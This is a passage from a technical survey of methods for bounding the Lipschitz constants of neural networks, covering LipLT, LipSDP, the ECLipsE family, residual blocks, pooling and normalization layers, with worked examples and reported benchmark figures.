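LipLT needs norms of matrix products, but it can compute them without multiplying the matrices. Power iteration on $M_3M_2M_1$ applies the three layers to a vector in order, then applies their transposes in reverse order. This also works for convolutions.

Treating every group separately would take 120 layer applications in each direction for eight layers, compared with 8 for the norm product. Fazlyab and colleagues reduce the time by batching. At each layer, the program gathers all the vectors that must pass through that layer next and processes them together. The number of sequential steps is then proportional to depth, as for the norm product, although the total arithmetic is still larger. In their timings on networks with up to 15 layers, run time grew roughly linearly with depth.

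As with single layers, power iteration alone doesn't give a proven upper bound. The shortcut also works only for Euclidean length. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions need row or column sums of each product, which generally requires forming the product explicitly.

ECLipsE-Fast is a different recursion that needs only one norm per layer. It carries forward a matrix rather than a single number, so it can limit the signal's growth differently in different directions. On $r$ copies of the tent it gives $(2\sqrt2)^r$, which lies between the averaged-operator bound of $2^r$ and the norm product of $4^r$. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* lets a constant at each layer vary between 0 and 2, where ECLipsE-Fast fixes it at 1. For a single tent, moving this constant towards 2 lowers the bound from 2.83 towards the exact value of 2.

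### Measured gains

Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipLT with the norm product on three trained convolutional networks. The values below are upper bounds on how fast the difference between any two class scores can change. Each is $\sqrt2$ times the bound for the whole network, because subtracting one score from another can increase a change by that factor.

| Data | Weight layers | Norm product | LipLT | Improvement | Greatest possible |
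|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 140 | 23.4 | 6.0 | 128 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 10 | 2,057 | 60.4 | 34 | 512 |

The bound improves by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 per activation layer. Applying LipLT directly to the difference between each pair of scores gives still smaller bounds. On MNIST these average 64, compared with 266 for the norm product on the same differences.

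Results on these networks may overstate LipLT's advantage, because their training penalized the LipLT bound itself. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network using the norm product instead, the two bounds were almost equal, so the norms of the grouped matrices must have been close to the products of the individual norms.

### A separate slope for each neuron

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, adapt LipLT to give local bounds. Their method subtracts a separate slope $s_i$ for each neuron and uses the slope limits that hold in the chosen region. With one hidden layer the bound is

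$$\|M_2SM_1\|+\|M_2\|\,\|RM_1\|,$$

where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of subtracted slopes and $R$ contains the steepest remaining slope for each neuron. If every ReLU is always on or always off in the region, we can subtract its slope exactly. Then $R$ is zero, and the bound equals the norm of the Jacobian.

When some neurons are uncertain, each neuron's own middle slope isn't always the best choice. Near the input (1, 1), the earlier five-neuron network reduces to

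$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

where the neuron with pre-activation $x_1+x_2$ is always on and the other is uncertain. Subtracting their middle slopes, 1 and 1/2, gives a bound of 2.58. Subtracting 1/2 from both gives 2, the exact local constant. Sharifi and Fazlyab therefore treat the slopes as quantities to optimize.

### Combining groups with absolute values

In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, grouping tightens the norm product by accounting for cancellation between neighbouring layers, while the absolute-value bound tightens it by avoiding multiplying one neuron's large incoming weights by another's large outgoing weights. Pintore and Després combine the two methods.

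For each set of cuts, we multiply the matrices within each group, keeping their signs, and then replace every entry of each group's product by its absolute value. We multiply the resulting matrices together and take the norm only at the end. The combined bound is the average of these norms over all sets of cuts. With three weight matrices it is

$$\tfrac14\Big(\|M_3M_2M_1\|+\big\||M_3M_2||M_1|\big\|+\big\||M_3||M_2M_1|\big\|+\big\||M_3||M_2||M_1|\big\|\Big).$$

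In ℓ1 or ℓ∞, it is never larger than either of the bounds it combines:

$$\text{all-masks}\le\text{combined}\le\min(\text{averaged-operator},\ \text{absolute-value})\le\text{norm product}.$$

This bound can't exceed the averaged-operator bound, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and taking absolute values leaves each group's norm unchanged. It also can't exceed the absolute-value bound, because each entry of $|M_2M_1|$ is at most the corresponding entry of $|M_2||M_1|$.

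Neither of the two older bounds is always smaller. For the tent, the averaged-operator bound is 2 and the absolute-value bound is 4. For the network with incoming weights 10 and 1, the ℓ∞ version of the averaged-operator bound is 65 and that of the absolute-value bound is 20. The combined bound is exact in both cases.

Pintore and Després compared the bounds on their 1,000 random networks, using the ℓ∞ norm. The absolute-value bound averaged 55 percent of the norm product, the averaged-operator bound 45 percent, the combined bound 29 percent and the all-masks bound 14 percent. The combined bound was therefore about twice as large as the all-masks bound on average.

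The combined bound did much better on the networks that approximate $x^2$. With six hidden layers and the original tent weights, it is 1.98, which is exact, while the averaged-operator bound is 66 and the absolute-value bound is 7. With the weights from $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$, the combined bound is not exact and grows linearly with depth, while the other bounds that Pintore and Després computed grow exponentially.

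The combined bound averages $2^{K-1}$ norms, and the recursion for $\theta_k$ doesn't apply directly because these norms don't split into one factor per group. But we can average the matrices first and take the norm once. The result is still valid, because every entry of the Jacobian is at most the corresponding entry of the average in absolute value. By the triangle inequality, it is also never larger than the combined bound. In ℓ∞ we only need the row sums of the average, which we can find by starting from $v_1=|M_1|\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and computing

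$$v_k=\frac{|M_k\cdots M_1|\mathbf 1}{2^{k-1}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{|M_k\cdots M_{i+1}|\,v_i}{2^{k-i}}.$$

The bound is the largest entry of $v_K$. Computing it takes $K(K+1)/2$ matrix products instead of exponentially many terms, but the program has to form each product explicitly, which takes a lot of computation for large convolutions.

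## What if each block of layers is certified by a semidefinite program?

The averaged-operator bound applies the same formula to every network, whereas LipSDP searches for the proof that gives the smallest Euclidean bound. The search is a semidefinite program, which minimizes a linear function of some unknowns. The constraint is that a symmetric matrix $A$, which depends linearly on the unknowns, must be positive semidefinite, meaning $v^\top Av\ge0$ for every vector $v$. Solvers find the global minimum in polynomial time, but are slow when the matrix is large.

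### The inequality for one hidden layer

Take two inputs to a network with one hidden ReLU layer. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the inputs, $\Delta v=M_1\Delta x$ the difference between the pre-activations, and $\Delta z$ the difference between the ReLU outputs. ReLU's slope stays between 0 and 1, so each $\Delta z_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$, and

$$\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ge0.$$

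The absolute value violates this inequality wherever its slope is −1, so a proof that uses it can go below the norm product.

To show that $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz bound, we need $\|M_2\Delta z\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$. We give each neuron a multiplier $t_i\ge0$ and require

$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|M_2\Delta z\|^2\;\ge\;2\sum_it_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. The right side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the left side can't be either. With $T=\mathrm{diag}(t_1,\dots,t_n)$, the requirement becomes the LipSDP inequality

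$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-M_1^\top T\\-TM_1&2T-M_2^\top M_2\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

where $\succeq0$ means positive semidefinite. The entries are linear in $\rho$ and the multipliers, so a solver can find the smallest $\rho$.

Each multiplier is the weight on one neuron's slope limits in the proof. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the bound, because its multiplier can change to compensate.

For the tent, the incoming weights are (2, −2) and the outgoing weights (−1, −1). With both multipliers equal to 1 and $\rho=4$, the matrix is

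$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&2\\-2&1&-1\\2&-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its quadratic form is $(2\Delta x-\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2$, which is never negative. The bound is therefore $\sqrt4=2$, the exact constant.

LipSDP never exceeds the norm product, because $T=\|M_2\|^2I$ and $\rho=\|M_1\|^2\|M_2\|^2$ always satisfy the inequality. It also can't go below the all-masks bound, because the changes $\Delta z=DM_1\Delta x$ satisfy the slope limits for every mask $D$, reachable or not. For the tent written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$, the best multipliers are 2 and 1, which give a bound of 4, the same as the all-masks bound.

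A deeper network has a diagonal matrix of multipliers for each hidden layer, and adding up all the slope inequalities gives one large matrix. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own multiplier, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but looser. Even the LipSDP-Layer bound is never larger than the averaged-operator bound. By duality, the LipSDP-Layer bound equals the largest root-mean-square output change over random vectors that obey each layer's slope limit on average. The triangle inequalities used to derive the averaged-operator bound also hold for root-mean-square lengths, so that bound applies to this output change too.

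### An invalid variant

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* also proposed a more accurate version of LipSDP whose multipliers couple pairs of neurons, so that $T$ is no longer diagonal. This version wrongly assumes that the difference between two neurons' changes obeys the same slope limits as a single neuron's change. For example, if two pre-activations both rise by 1 while one ReLU is on and the other is off, the output changes differ by 1 although the pre-activation changes are equal.

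The ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ shows the damage. It has slope 1 between 0 and 1, but with

$$T=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

the inequality holds for $\rho=0$, which would make the function constant. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) identified the error with a cosine-like network for which the coupled version accepts an arbitrarily small bound.

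Diagonal multipliers avoid the problem, but the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still cites the refuted lemma for its set of multipliers. The error also affects *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022), which splits the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones without losing accuracy. The method has a setting meant to tighten the bound further, but *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) reports that the bound is valid only when this setting is zero.

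### Cutting the network into blocks

For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani put the cost of LipSDP at order $n^4m^4$, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16. (Their later paper on ECLipsE-Gen-Local calls the growth exponential in depth, but this count is polynomial.)

The block bound splits the network into blocks of consecutive layers, solves one semidefinite program per block and multiplies the results. Each block begins and ends with an affine layer, and the bound uses only the fact that the ReLUs between blocks are 1-Lipschitz. With three equal blocks, this takes about 27 times less computation than solving one program for the whole network, and the three programs can run in parallel.

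Inside a block, the program still accounts for misalignment and for neurons that are off. The only information that crosses a cut is one number, the largest possible stretch. For the tent networks with merged affine layers, LipSDP halves the norm product once for each ReLU layer inside a block, but not for one at a cut. Twelve copies of the tent have a true constant of 4,096 and a norm product of about 16.8 million. LipSDP on the whole network gives the exact constant. Cutting the network into three blocks puts two ReLU layers at cuts, so the bound is $4{,}096\times2^2=16{,}384$.

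If every block is a single layer, multiplying the block bounds gives the same result as multiplying the layer norms. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, prove that the program for each layer then returns that layer's squared spectral norm.

The bound depends on where the cuts are as well as how many there are. The earlier network of four layers that each send $(a,b)$ to $(b,3a)$ has a true constant of 9. Cutting in the middle gives two blocks with constant 3, and so an exact bound of 9. Cutting after the first layer gives blocks with constants 3 and 9, and so a bound of 27.

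### Carrying an ellipsoid through the network

We can avoid cuts and still work on one layer at a time by passing a matrix forward instead of a number. The first affine layer maps the set of input changes of length at most 1 to an ellipsoid, which the matrix $E_1=M_1M_1^\top$ describes. The square roots of the eigenvalues of $E_1$ are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

Suppose that the changes before the ReLUs of layer $k$ lie in the ellipsoid of $E_k$, so that each has the form $v=E_k^{1/2}s$ with $\|s\|\le1$. The slope inequalities with multipliers $T_k$ give $z^\top T_kz\le z^\top T_kv$ for the change $z$ after the ReLUs. Therefore

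$$2z^\top T_kz\le2\,(E_k^{1/2}T_kz)\cdot s\le z^\top T_kE_kT_kz+1.$$

The change $z$ thus satisfies $z^\top C_kz\le1$, where

$$C_k=2T_k-T_kE_kT_k.$$

If $C_k$ is positive definite, this is another ellipsoid, and the next affine layer turns it into the ellipsoid of

$$E_{k+1}=M_{k+1}C_k^{-1}M_{k+1}^\top.$$

The final bound is $\sqrt{\|E_K\|}$, the longest half-axis at the output.

Two of these layers show why directions matter. After the first layer, the changes lie in an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 3, but the norm product uses only the 3, as if the changes filled a circle of that radius. With multipliers 1 and 1/9, the same ellipse still bounds the changes after the ReLUs. The second layer stretches the ellipse's short axis by a factor of 3 and keeps the length of its long axis, so the result is a circle of radius 3 and the bound is 3, which is exact.

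These carried matrices are layer-wise metrics, in the terminology of *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). Each defines a way of measuring length inside the network that fits the layers before it.

### ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast

Xu and Sivaranjani proved that checking these small matrices one after another is equivalent to checking the large LipSDP matrix. Any loss of tightness therefore comes from how a method chooses the multipliers.

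At each layer $k$, ECLipsE chooses the multipliers by solving a small semidefinite program for the diagonal $T_k$ that makes $\|E_{k+1}\|$ as small as possible. With one hidden layer, this is the same problem as LipSDP. In deeper networks, a choice that is best for the next layer can be bad for later ones. With four of the layers above, many choices of multipliers give the same minimum at the second ReLU layer. Some of them lead to the exact bound of 9, but others lead to bounds as high as 27. LipSDP optimizes all the multipliers together and gives 9.

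ECLipsE-Fast needs no solver. It gives every neuron in a layer the same multiplier,

$$T_k=\frac1{\|E_k\|}I,$$

which minimizes the longest half-axis after the ReLUs without considering the next layer's weights. In the two-layer example both multipliers are 1/9. The ellipse's short half-axis then grows from 1 to about 2.2 at the ReLUs, and the bound is about 6.5, between the exact 3 and the norm product of 9.

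The computation required is of order $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast, so both grow only linearly with depth. The table gives Xu and Sivaranjani's results on a laptop for random ReLU networks with 80 neurons per layer, with bounds shown as percentages of the norm product.

| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 100 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 76.5% | 303 s | none | over 15 min |
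| ECLipsE | 76.5% | 28 s | 55.7% | 157 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 87.8% | 125 s | none | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 88.1% | 0.05 s | 75.1% | 0.14 s |

Choosing multipliers layer by layer lost almost no accuracy here. On 50 layers of 200 neurons, a block version of LipSDP-Neuron gave a bound of 78.5 percent of the norm product and ECLipsE gave 77.3 percent, each in about 23 minutes. Width is a bigger obstacle for ECLipsE, which failed to finish within 30 minutes on 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.

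All these gains are surprisingly small for random networks. With zero-mean Gaussian weights, the averaged-operator bound for ten wide square layers is about a sixth of the norm product, and the LipSDP-Layer bound can't be larger than that. Yet on the ten-layer network with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Layer was only 9 percent below the norm product. The weights therefore probably had a nonzero mean, since Xu and Sivaranjani say only that they were normally distributed. A nonzero mean pushes every layer's dominant directions towards the vector of ones, which aligns the layers and makes the norm product nearly tight. This effect grows with width, and the bounds did get closer to the norm product in wider networks. For 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast went from 62 percent of the norm product at 20 neurons per layer to 91 percent at 1,000. These experiments are good evidence about speed and closeness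 to LipSDP, but they may be weak evidence about the gain on other networks.

The same experiments seem to show that the averaged-operator bound is much tighter than LipSDP's, which is impossible. The two-layer networks have a single ReLU layer, so the averaged-operator bound must be at least half the norm product, but the published values are about 46 percent of it. Doubling these values makes them nearly equal to the LipSDP-Layer values, so the code probably dropped a factor of 2.

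### Closed-form multipliers that fit the network better

ECLipsE-Fast's multiplier is only one of many valid choices. Any positive diagonal $T_k$ works if $T_k^{-1}-\frac12E_k$ is positive definite, because $C_k$ is then positive definite too. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* gives four closed-form families:

- ECLipsE-SN is ECLipsE-Fast with the adjustable constant mentioned earlier, here called $c$.
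- ECLipsE-GC gives neuron $i$ the multiplier $c/\sum_j|(E_k)_{ij}|$, again with $c$ between 0 and 2. It needs only row sums, so it avoids computing a spectral norm at each layer.
- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the neurons before taking the row sums.
- ECLipsE-Shift separates the diagonal of $\frac12E_k$ from the rest and takes the spectral norm of the rest only.

In the example with half-axes 1 and 3, ECLipsE-GC with $c=1$ gives exactly the multipliers 1 and 1/9. Its bound stays exact no matter how many of these layers we add, because the carried matrix stays diagonal.

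No family is always best, but each gives a valid bound, so a program can try several values of $c$ and keep the smallest result. On a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-Shift lowered the bound from 18.8 to 17.3. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-GC lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound from 74.6 to 67.6 and took less time. Xu and Sivaranjani had reported the same ECLipsE-Fast bound for a network of this size, along with a norm product of 95.3 and an ECLipsE bound of 57.7, which took 189 seconds to compute. If the two networks are the same, as the matching value suggests, ECLipsE-GC closes about two-fifths of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE.

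The best value of $c$ in ECLipsE-SN depends on the network. Setting $c=1.3$ improved the bounds for all four digit classifiers but worsened them for the random networks.

### Narrowing the slopes near an input

The methods so far allow every ReLU any slope from 0 to 1, so they give global bounds. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, by Xu and Sivaranjani, uses the carried matrix to narrow the slopes within a ball around an input. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $E_k$ is the square of a Lipschitz bound for neuron $i$'s pre-activation. If the ball has radius $\delta$, the pre-activation therefore stays within

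$$\delta\sqrt{(E_k)_{ii}}$$

of its value at the centre. If this range lies entirely above or below zero, the slope of a ReLU is fixed. For smooth activations such as tanh, the range narrows the slope limits without fixing the slope.

The method then chooses multipliers for the narrower limits, computes the next carried matrix and continues to the next layer. If every slope in a layer is fixed, the method merges that layer into the next one exactly. Narrower limits can lower the optimal LipSDP bound but cannot raise it, although choosing multipliers one layer at a time may not reach that optimum.

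Of the three versions, Acc solves a small program with one multiplier per neuron, Fast solves one with a single multiplier per layer, and CF uses a closed formula. The computation grows linearly with depth in all three. CF takes almost no time, but it has to replace every positive lower bound on a slope with 0, so it can use the fact that a ReLU is off but not the fact that it is on.

On small random ReLU networks and a ball of radius 1, Acc was about as tight as LipSDP-Neuron or tighter, and its run time grew much more slowly with depth. The gain was far larger for small balls. For a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the norm product was about $3\times10^{10}$, while the gradient norm at the centre was 0.0015. Acc's bound fell sharply at a radius of 1/25 and Fast's at 1/125, and both approached the gradient norm as the ball shrank further. Since the gradient norm is a lower bound on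 the local constant, both bounds were nearly tight for the smallest balls.

In another test, on 40 layers of 100 neurons, Acc's bound was more than $10^7$ times smaller than the one from applying LipSDP-Neuron to ten-layer blocks. But the block bound holds for all inputs, so much of this gap may be a real difference between the local and global Lipschitz constants.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested Fast on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The norm product was 236. Fast's local bounds certified perturbations on average 6.1 times larger than the norm product did.

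## How are skip connections, pooling and normalization layers bounded?

Most of the refinements so far apply to a plain chain of weight matrices and activations. Image classifiers such as ResNet50 also have skip connections, pooling and normalization layers. We can bound the Lipschitz constant of each and multiply it into the norm product. Some of these bounds are exact and don't loosen the product, but others are hundreds of times larger than the amount by which the layer stretches differences between typical inputs.

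### Residual blocks

A residual block computes $h(x)=x+g(x)$. The branch $g$ is usually two or three layers, and the skip connection carries $x$ past them unchanged. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$\|h(x)-h(y)\|\le\|x-y\|+\|g(x)-g(y)\|\le(1+L)\|x-y\|.$$

A chain of $N$ such blocks therefore has a bound of $(1+L)^N$. With $L=1$ this is $2^N$, which is about a million for 20 blocks and about $10^{15}$ for 50.

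For a chain of blocks, multiplying the blocks' bounds gives the same result as summing the bounds of all paths, because $(1+L_1)(1+L_2)=1+L_1+L_2+L_1L_2$, where the right-hand side has one term for each path. Luo and colleagues, however, describe the product as significantly tighter than the sum.

The bound is exact if the output of every branch changes in the same direction as that of its skip connection. For example, if $g(x)=x$, each block doubles its input, so $N$ blocks have a Lipschitz constant of $2^N$. The bound is loose when the two changes cancel, as in the earlier example $x-x$, because the triangle inequality adds their lengths and ignores the angle between them.

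Partial cancellation causes the same problem. The block $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has slope 1 for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its true constant is 1, while the simple rule gives 2. Fifty copies in a row compute the same function as one copy, but their bound is $2^{50}$.

The loop transformation fixes this. Splitting ReLU into its middle slope and a remainder gives

$$x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=x-\tfrac12x-\tfrac12|x|=\tfrac12x-\tfrac12|x|,$$

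and the bound is $\frac12+\frac12=1$, which is exact. For $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ the same steps give $\frac32+\frac12=2$, which is also exact.

Fazlyab and colleagues prove the general version for a block $h(x)=Hx+G\phi(Wx)$ whose activation slopes lie between $a$ and $b$:

$$L(h)\le\Big\|H+\frac{a+b}2\,GW\Big\|+\frac{b-a}2\,\|G\|\,\|W\|.$$

In an ordinary residual block, $H$ is the identity. The bound never exceeds the simple one, $\|H\|+b\|G\|\|W\|$, because splitting its first norm with the triangle inequality gives the simple bound.

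The transformation can also track cancellation and misalignment across several blocks. Number the blocks from 0 to $N-1$, and let $\hat H_k=H_k+\frac{a+b}2G_kW_k$ be the linear part of block $k$ after the transformation. The recursion is

$$m_k=\|W_k\hat H_{k-1}\cdots\hat H_0\|+\frac{b-a}2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\|W_k\hat H_{k-1}\cdots\hat H_{j+1}G_j\|\,m_j,\qquad m_0=\|W_0\|.$$

Setting $W_N$ to the identity makes $m_N$ a bound for the whole network.

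For example, suppose a network has $N$ inputs and $N$ blocks, and each block adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ to a different coordinate $x_i$. No coordinate can more than double, so the true constant is 2. Bounding the blocks one at a time gives $2^N$, with or without the loop transformation, while the recursion gives $(N+3)/2$, which is 26.5 for 50 blocks.

### Residual blocks that never expand distances

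Another option is to change the block so that its bound stays small. The weighted block $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha g(x)$ has a constant of at most $1-\alpha+\alpha L$, which is at most 1 whenever $L\le1$. Newhouse and colleagues use $\alpha=1/(2N)$ in a transformer with $2N$ residual connections. Even if every branch has a constant of 2, the product of the blocks' bounds is $(1+\frac1{2N})^{2N}$, which stays below $e\approx2.72$ at any depth.

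A block can also be 1-Lipschitz because its two parts share weights. For ReLU, one such block is

$$h(x)=x-W^\top T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),$$

where $T$ is a positive diagonal matrix with $TWW^\top T\preceq2T$. (For symmetric matrices, $A\preceq B$ means that $B-A$ is positive semidefinite.) With activation mask $D$, the Jacobian is $J=I-W^\top TDW$, and

$$J^\top J=I-2W^\top TDW+W^\top D\,(TWW^\top T)\,DW\preceq I-2W^\top T(D-D^2)W\preceq I.$$

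The last step holds because mask entries lie between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is $T=\frac2{\|W\|^2}I$.

The other bounds can fail to establish this guarantee. For example, if $W$ is the row $(1, 0)$, the block sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-|x_1|,x_2)$ and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the simple rule gives a bound of 3 and the loop transformation gives 2.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues introduced this family of layers in 2023. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that a long stack of them can shrink distances too much, because each layer's true Lipschitz constant may be below 1, so they add a scale factor that lets the designer choose each layer's bound.

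Some networks concatenate the outputs of two branches instead of adding them. The squared length of the combined output is the sum of the branches' squared lengths, so branches with Lipschitz bounds $L_1$ and $L_2$ have a combined Euclidean bound of $\sqrt{L_1^2+L_2^2}$, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For example, concatenating $x$ with a 1-Lipschitz $g(x)$ gives a bound of $\sqrt2$, while adding them gives 2.

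### Pooling and overlapping windows

A pooling layer shrinks an image by replacing each small window of pixels with its average or maximum. The stride is the distance between neighbouring windows.

Average pooling is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of its matrix. For non-overlapping windows of $\ell$ entries, each row of the matrix holds $\ell$ copies of $1/\ell$. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) shows that the Euclidean operator norm is then $1/\sqrt\ell$. We can also multiply the pooling matrix by the next layer's weights before taking the norm.

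Max pooling is nonlinear, but the maximum of a window never changes by more than the largest change to any entry in it. If the windows don't overlap, the layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in all the usual norms. If they do overlap, one pixel can be the maximum of several windows. For example, pooling the row (0, 1, 0) in overlapping pairs gives (1, 1). Raising the middle entry by 0.1 raises both outputs by 0.1, so the output moves $\sqrt2$ times as far as the input in Euclidean distance.

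If each pixel appears in at most $m$ windows, max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of at most $m^{1/p}$ in the ℓp norm, according to *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). For $k$-by-$k$ windows with stride $s$, Avant and Morgansen (2021) give $m=\lceil k/s\rceil^2$, with $k/s$ rounded up before squaring, in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*. The table lists the resulting bounds for two common layouts.

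| Layer | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max, 2-by-2 windows, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max, 3-by-3 windows, stride 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average, 2-by-2 windows, stride 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average, 3-by-3 windows, stride 2 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 |

The ℓ2 value in the last row comes from a formula in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020). It is slightly loose, since the exact norm approaches 5/9 on large images. The other values are exact if the image is large enough.

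Avant and Morgansen say that people sometimes ignore the overlap between pooling windows. The optimal-transport paper, for example, calls max pooling 1-Lipschitz without requiring that the windows don't overlap. AlexNet has three max-pooling layers with 3-by-3 windows and stride 2, so ignoring the overlap would make its Euclidean bound 8 times too small.

Semidefinite programs can also include pooling layers. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) passes a matrix from layer to layer, much as ECLipsE does. Average pooling doesn't restrict the structure of this matrix, but max pooling requires it to be diagonal, probably because different channels can take their maximum from different pixels, so the layer doesn't preserve relationships between channels.

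### Two ways to split max pooling

The averaged-operator bound needs a fixed linear part that it can merge with neighbouring layers. Pintore and Després extract one from max pooling in two ways. Their explicit method uses

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

and handles larger windows by taking maxima of pairs, first along rows and then along columns. The unknown part is a sign multiplying the fixed row (1, −1), so both halves can merge with the layer before.

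The implicit method splits the whole window at once. The maximum is half the sum of all the entries, plus half the result of subtracting all the other entries from the largest. This needs fewer terms, but the second part contains a matrix whose signs depend on the input, so only the first part can merge.

Both methods overestimate the Lipschitz constant of pooling in most norms. For two entries, the ℓ∞ norms of the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 2, so the bound is $\frac12\cdot2+\frac12\cdot2=2$, although the true constant is 1. The bound is $\sqrt2$ in ℓ2 and is exact only in ℓ1. For a 2-by-2 window, both methods give an ℓ∞ bound of 4. For a 3-by-3 window, the explicit method gives 16 and the implicit one gives 9.

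Pintore and Després found far smaller bounds with the implicit method than with the explicit one on trained digit classifiers, but the gap probably comes from how their program assembled the explicit matrices, so it is weak evidence about which method is better. For a network with two max-pooling layers and convolutions of 5 and 10 filters, the ℓ∞ norm product was $3.9\times10^5$ with the implicit method and $9.8\times10^8$ with the explicit one. The ratio is 2,500, the square of $5\times10$. For a network with 10 and 20 filters, it is 40,000, the square of $10\times20$. Pooling treats each channel separately, so the number of filters shouldn't affect the comparison.

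It may also be better not to split. If the windows are 2 by 2, as in the paper's formulas, using the true ℓ∞ constant of 1 for both pooling layers divides the smaller network's norm product by 16, to about 25,000. This is lower than the combined bound of 33,280 that Pintore and Després computed with the implicit method. For the larger network, the two bounds are nearly equal.

### Batch normalization

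Batch normalization rescales each channel by its mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. During training these come from the current batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on the others. At test time they are fixed numbers, and the layer computes

$$\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_i.$$

The gain $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is an affine map with a diagonal matrix $S$, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}$.

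Multiplying this constant by the norm of the preceding layer can give a very loose bound. Suppose the preceding layer has weights $M=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and its inputs each have variance 1. Its two output channels have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. With gains of 1 and a negligible $\varepsilon$, batch normalization multiplies these channels by 0.1 and 10, so $S=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$. Both $M$ and $S$ have norm 10, so the product of their norms is 100, but $SM$ is the identity, which has norm 1.

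Batch normalization tends to create this situation, because a channel with large weights usually has a large variance and so gets a small scale. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore compute one norm for each convolution together with its batch normalization. Since $\|SM\|\le\|S\|\|M\|$, merging never loosens the bound.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also use the test-time formula as a penalty during training. The formula isn't a valid bound during training, because the variances change with the batch, but they found that the penalty still kept the Lipschitz bound under control.

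### Layer normalization

Layer normalization uses the mean and variance of the entries within a single input vector. We can't merge it into a weight matrix, because its scale changes with the input. For a vector with $d$ entries, let $P$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean from every entry. Leaving out the gains and shifts, the layer computes

$$\frac{Px}{\sigma(x)},\qquad\sigma(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\|Px\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

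Differentiating the numerator and the denominator gives the Jacobian

$$J(x)=\frac1{\sigma(x)}\Big(P-\frac{(Px)(Px)^\top}{d\,\sigma(x)^2}\Big).$$

The matrix in brackets sends the vector of ones to zero, since adding the same number to every entry changes nothing. It multiplies the direction of $Px$ by $\varepsilon/\sigma(x)^2$, which is at most 1, because stretching the vector hardly changes the output. It leaves every direction perpendicular to these two unchanged. Its norm is therefore at most 1, so $\|J(x)\|\le1/\sigma(x)\le1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Including the gains, we get

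$$L\le\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt\varepsilon},$$

the bound that *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives in this way. For gains of 1 and the common setting $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, it is about 316. The bound is exact for equal gains, because an input whose entries are all equal has $\sigma(x)=\sqrt\varepsilon$.

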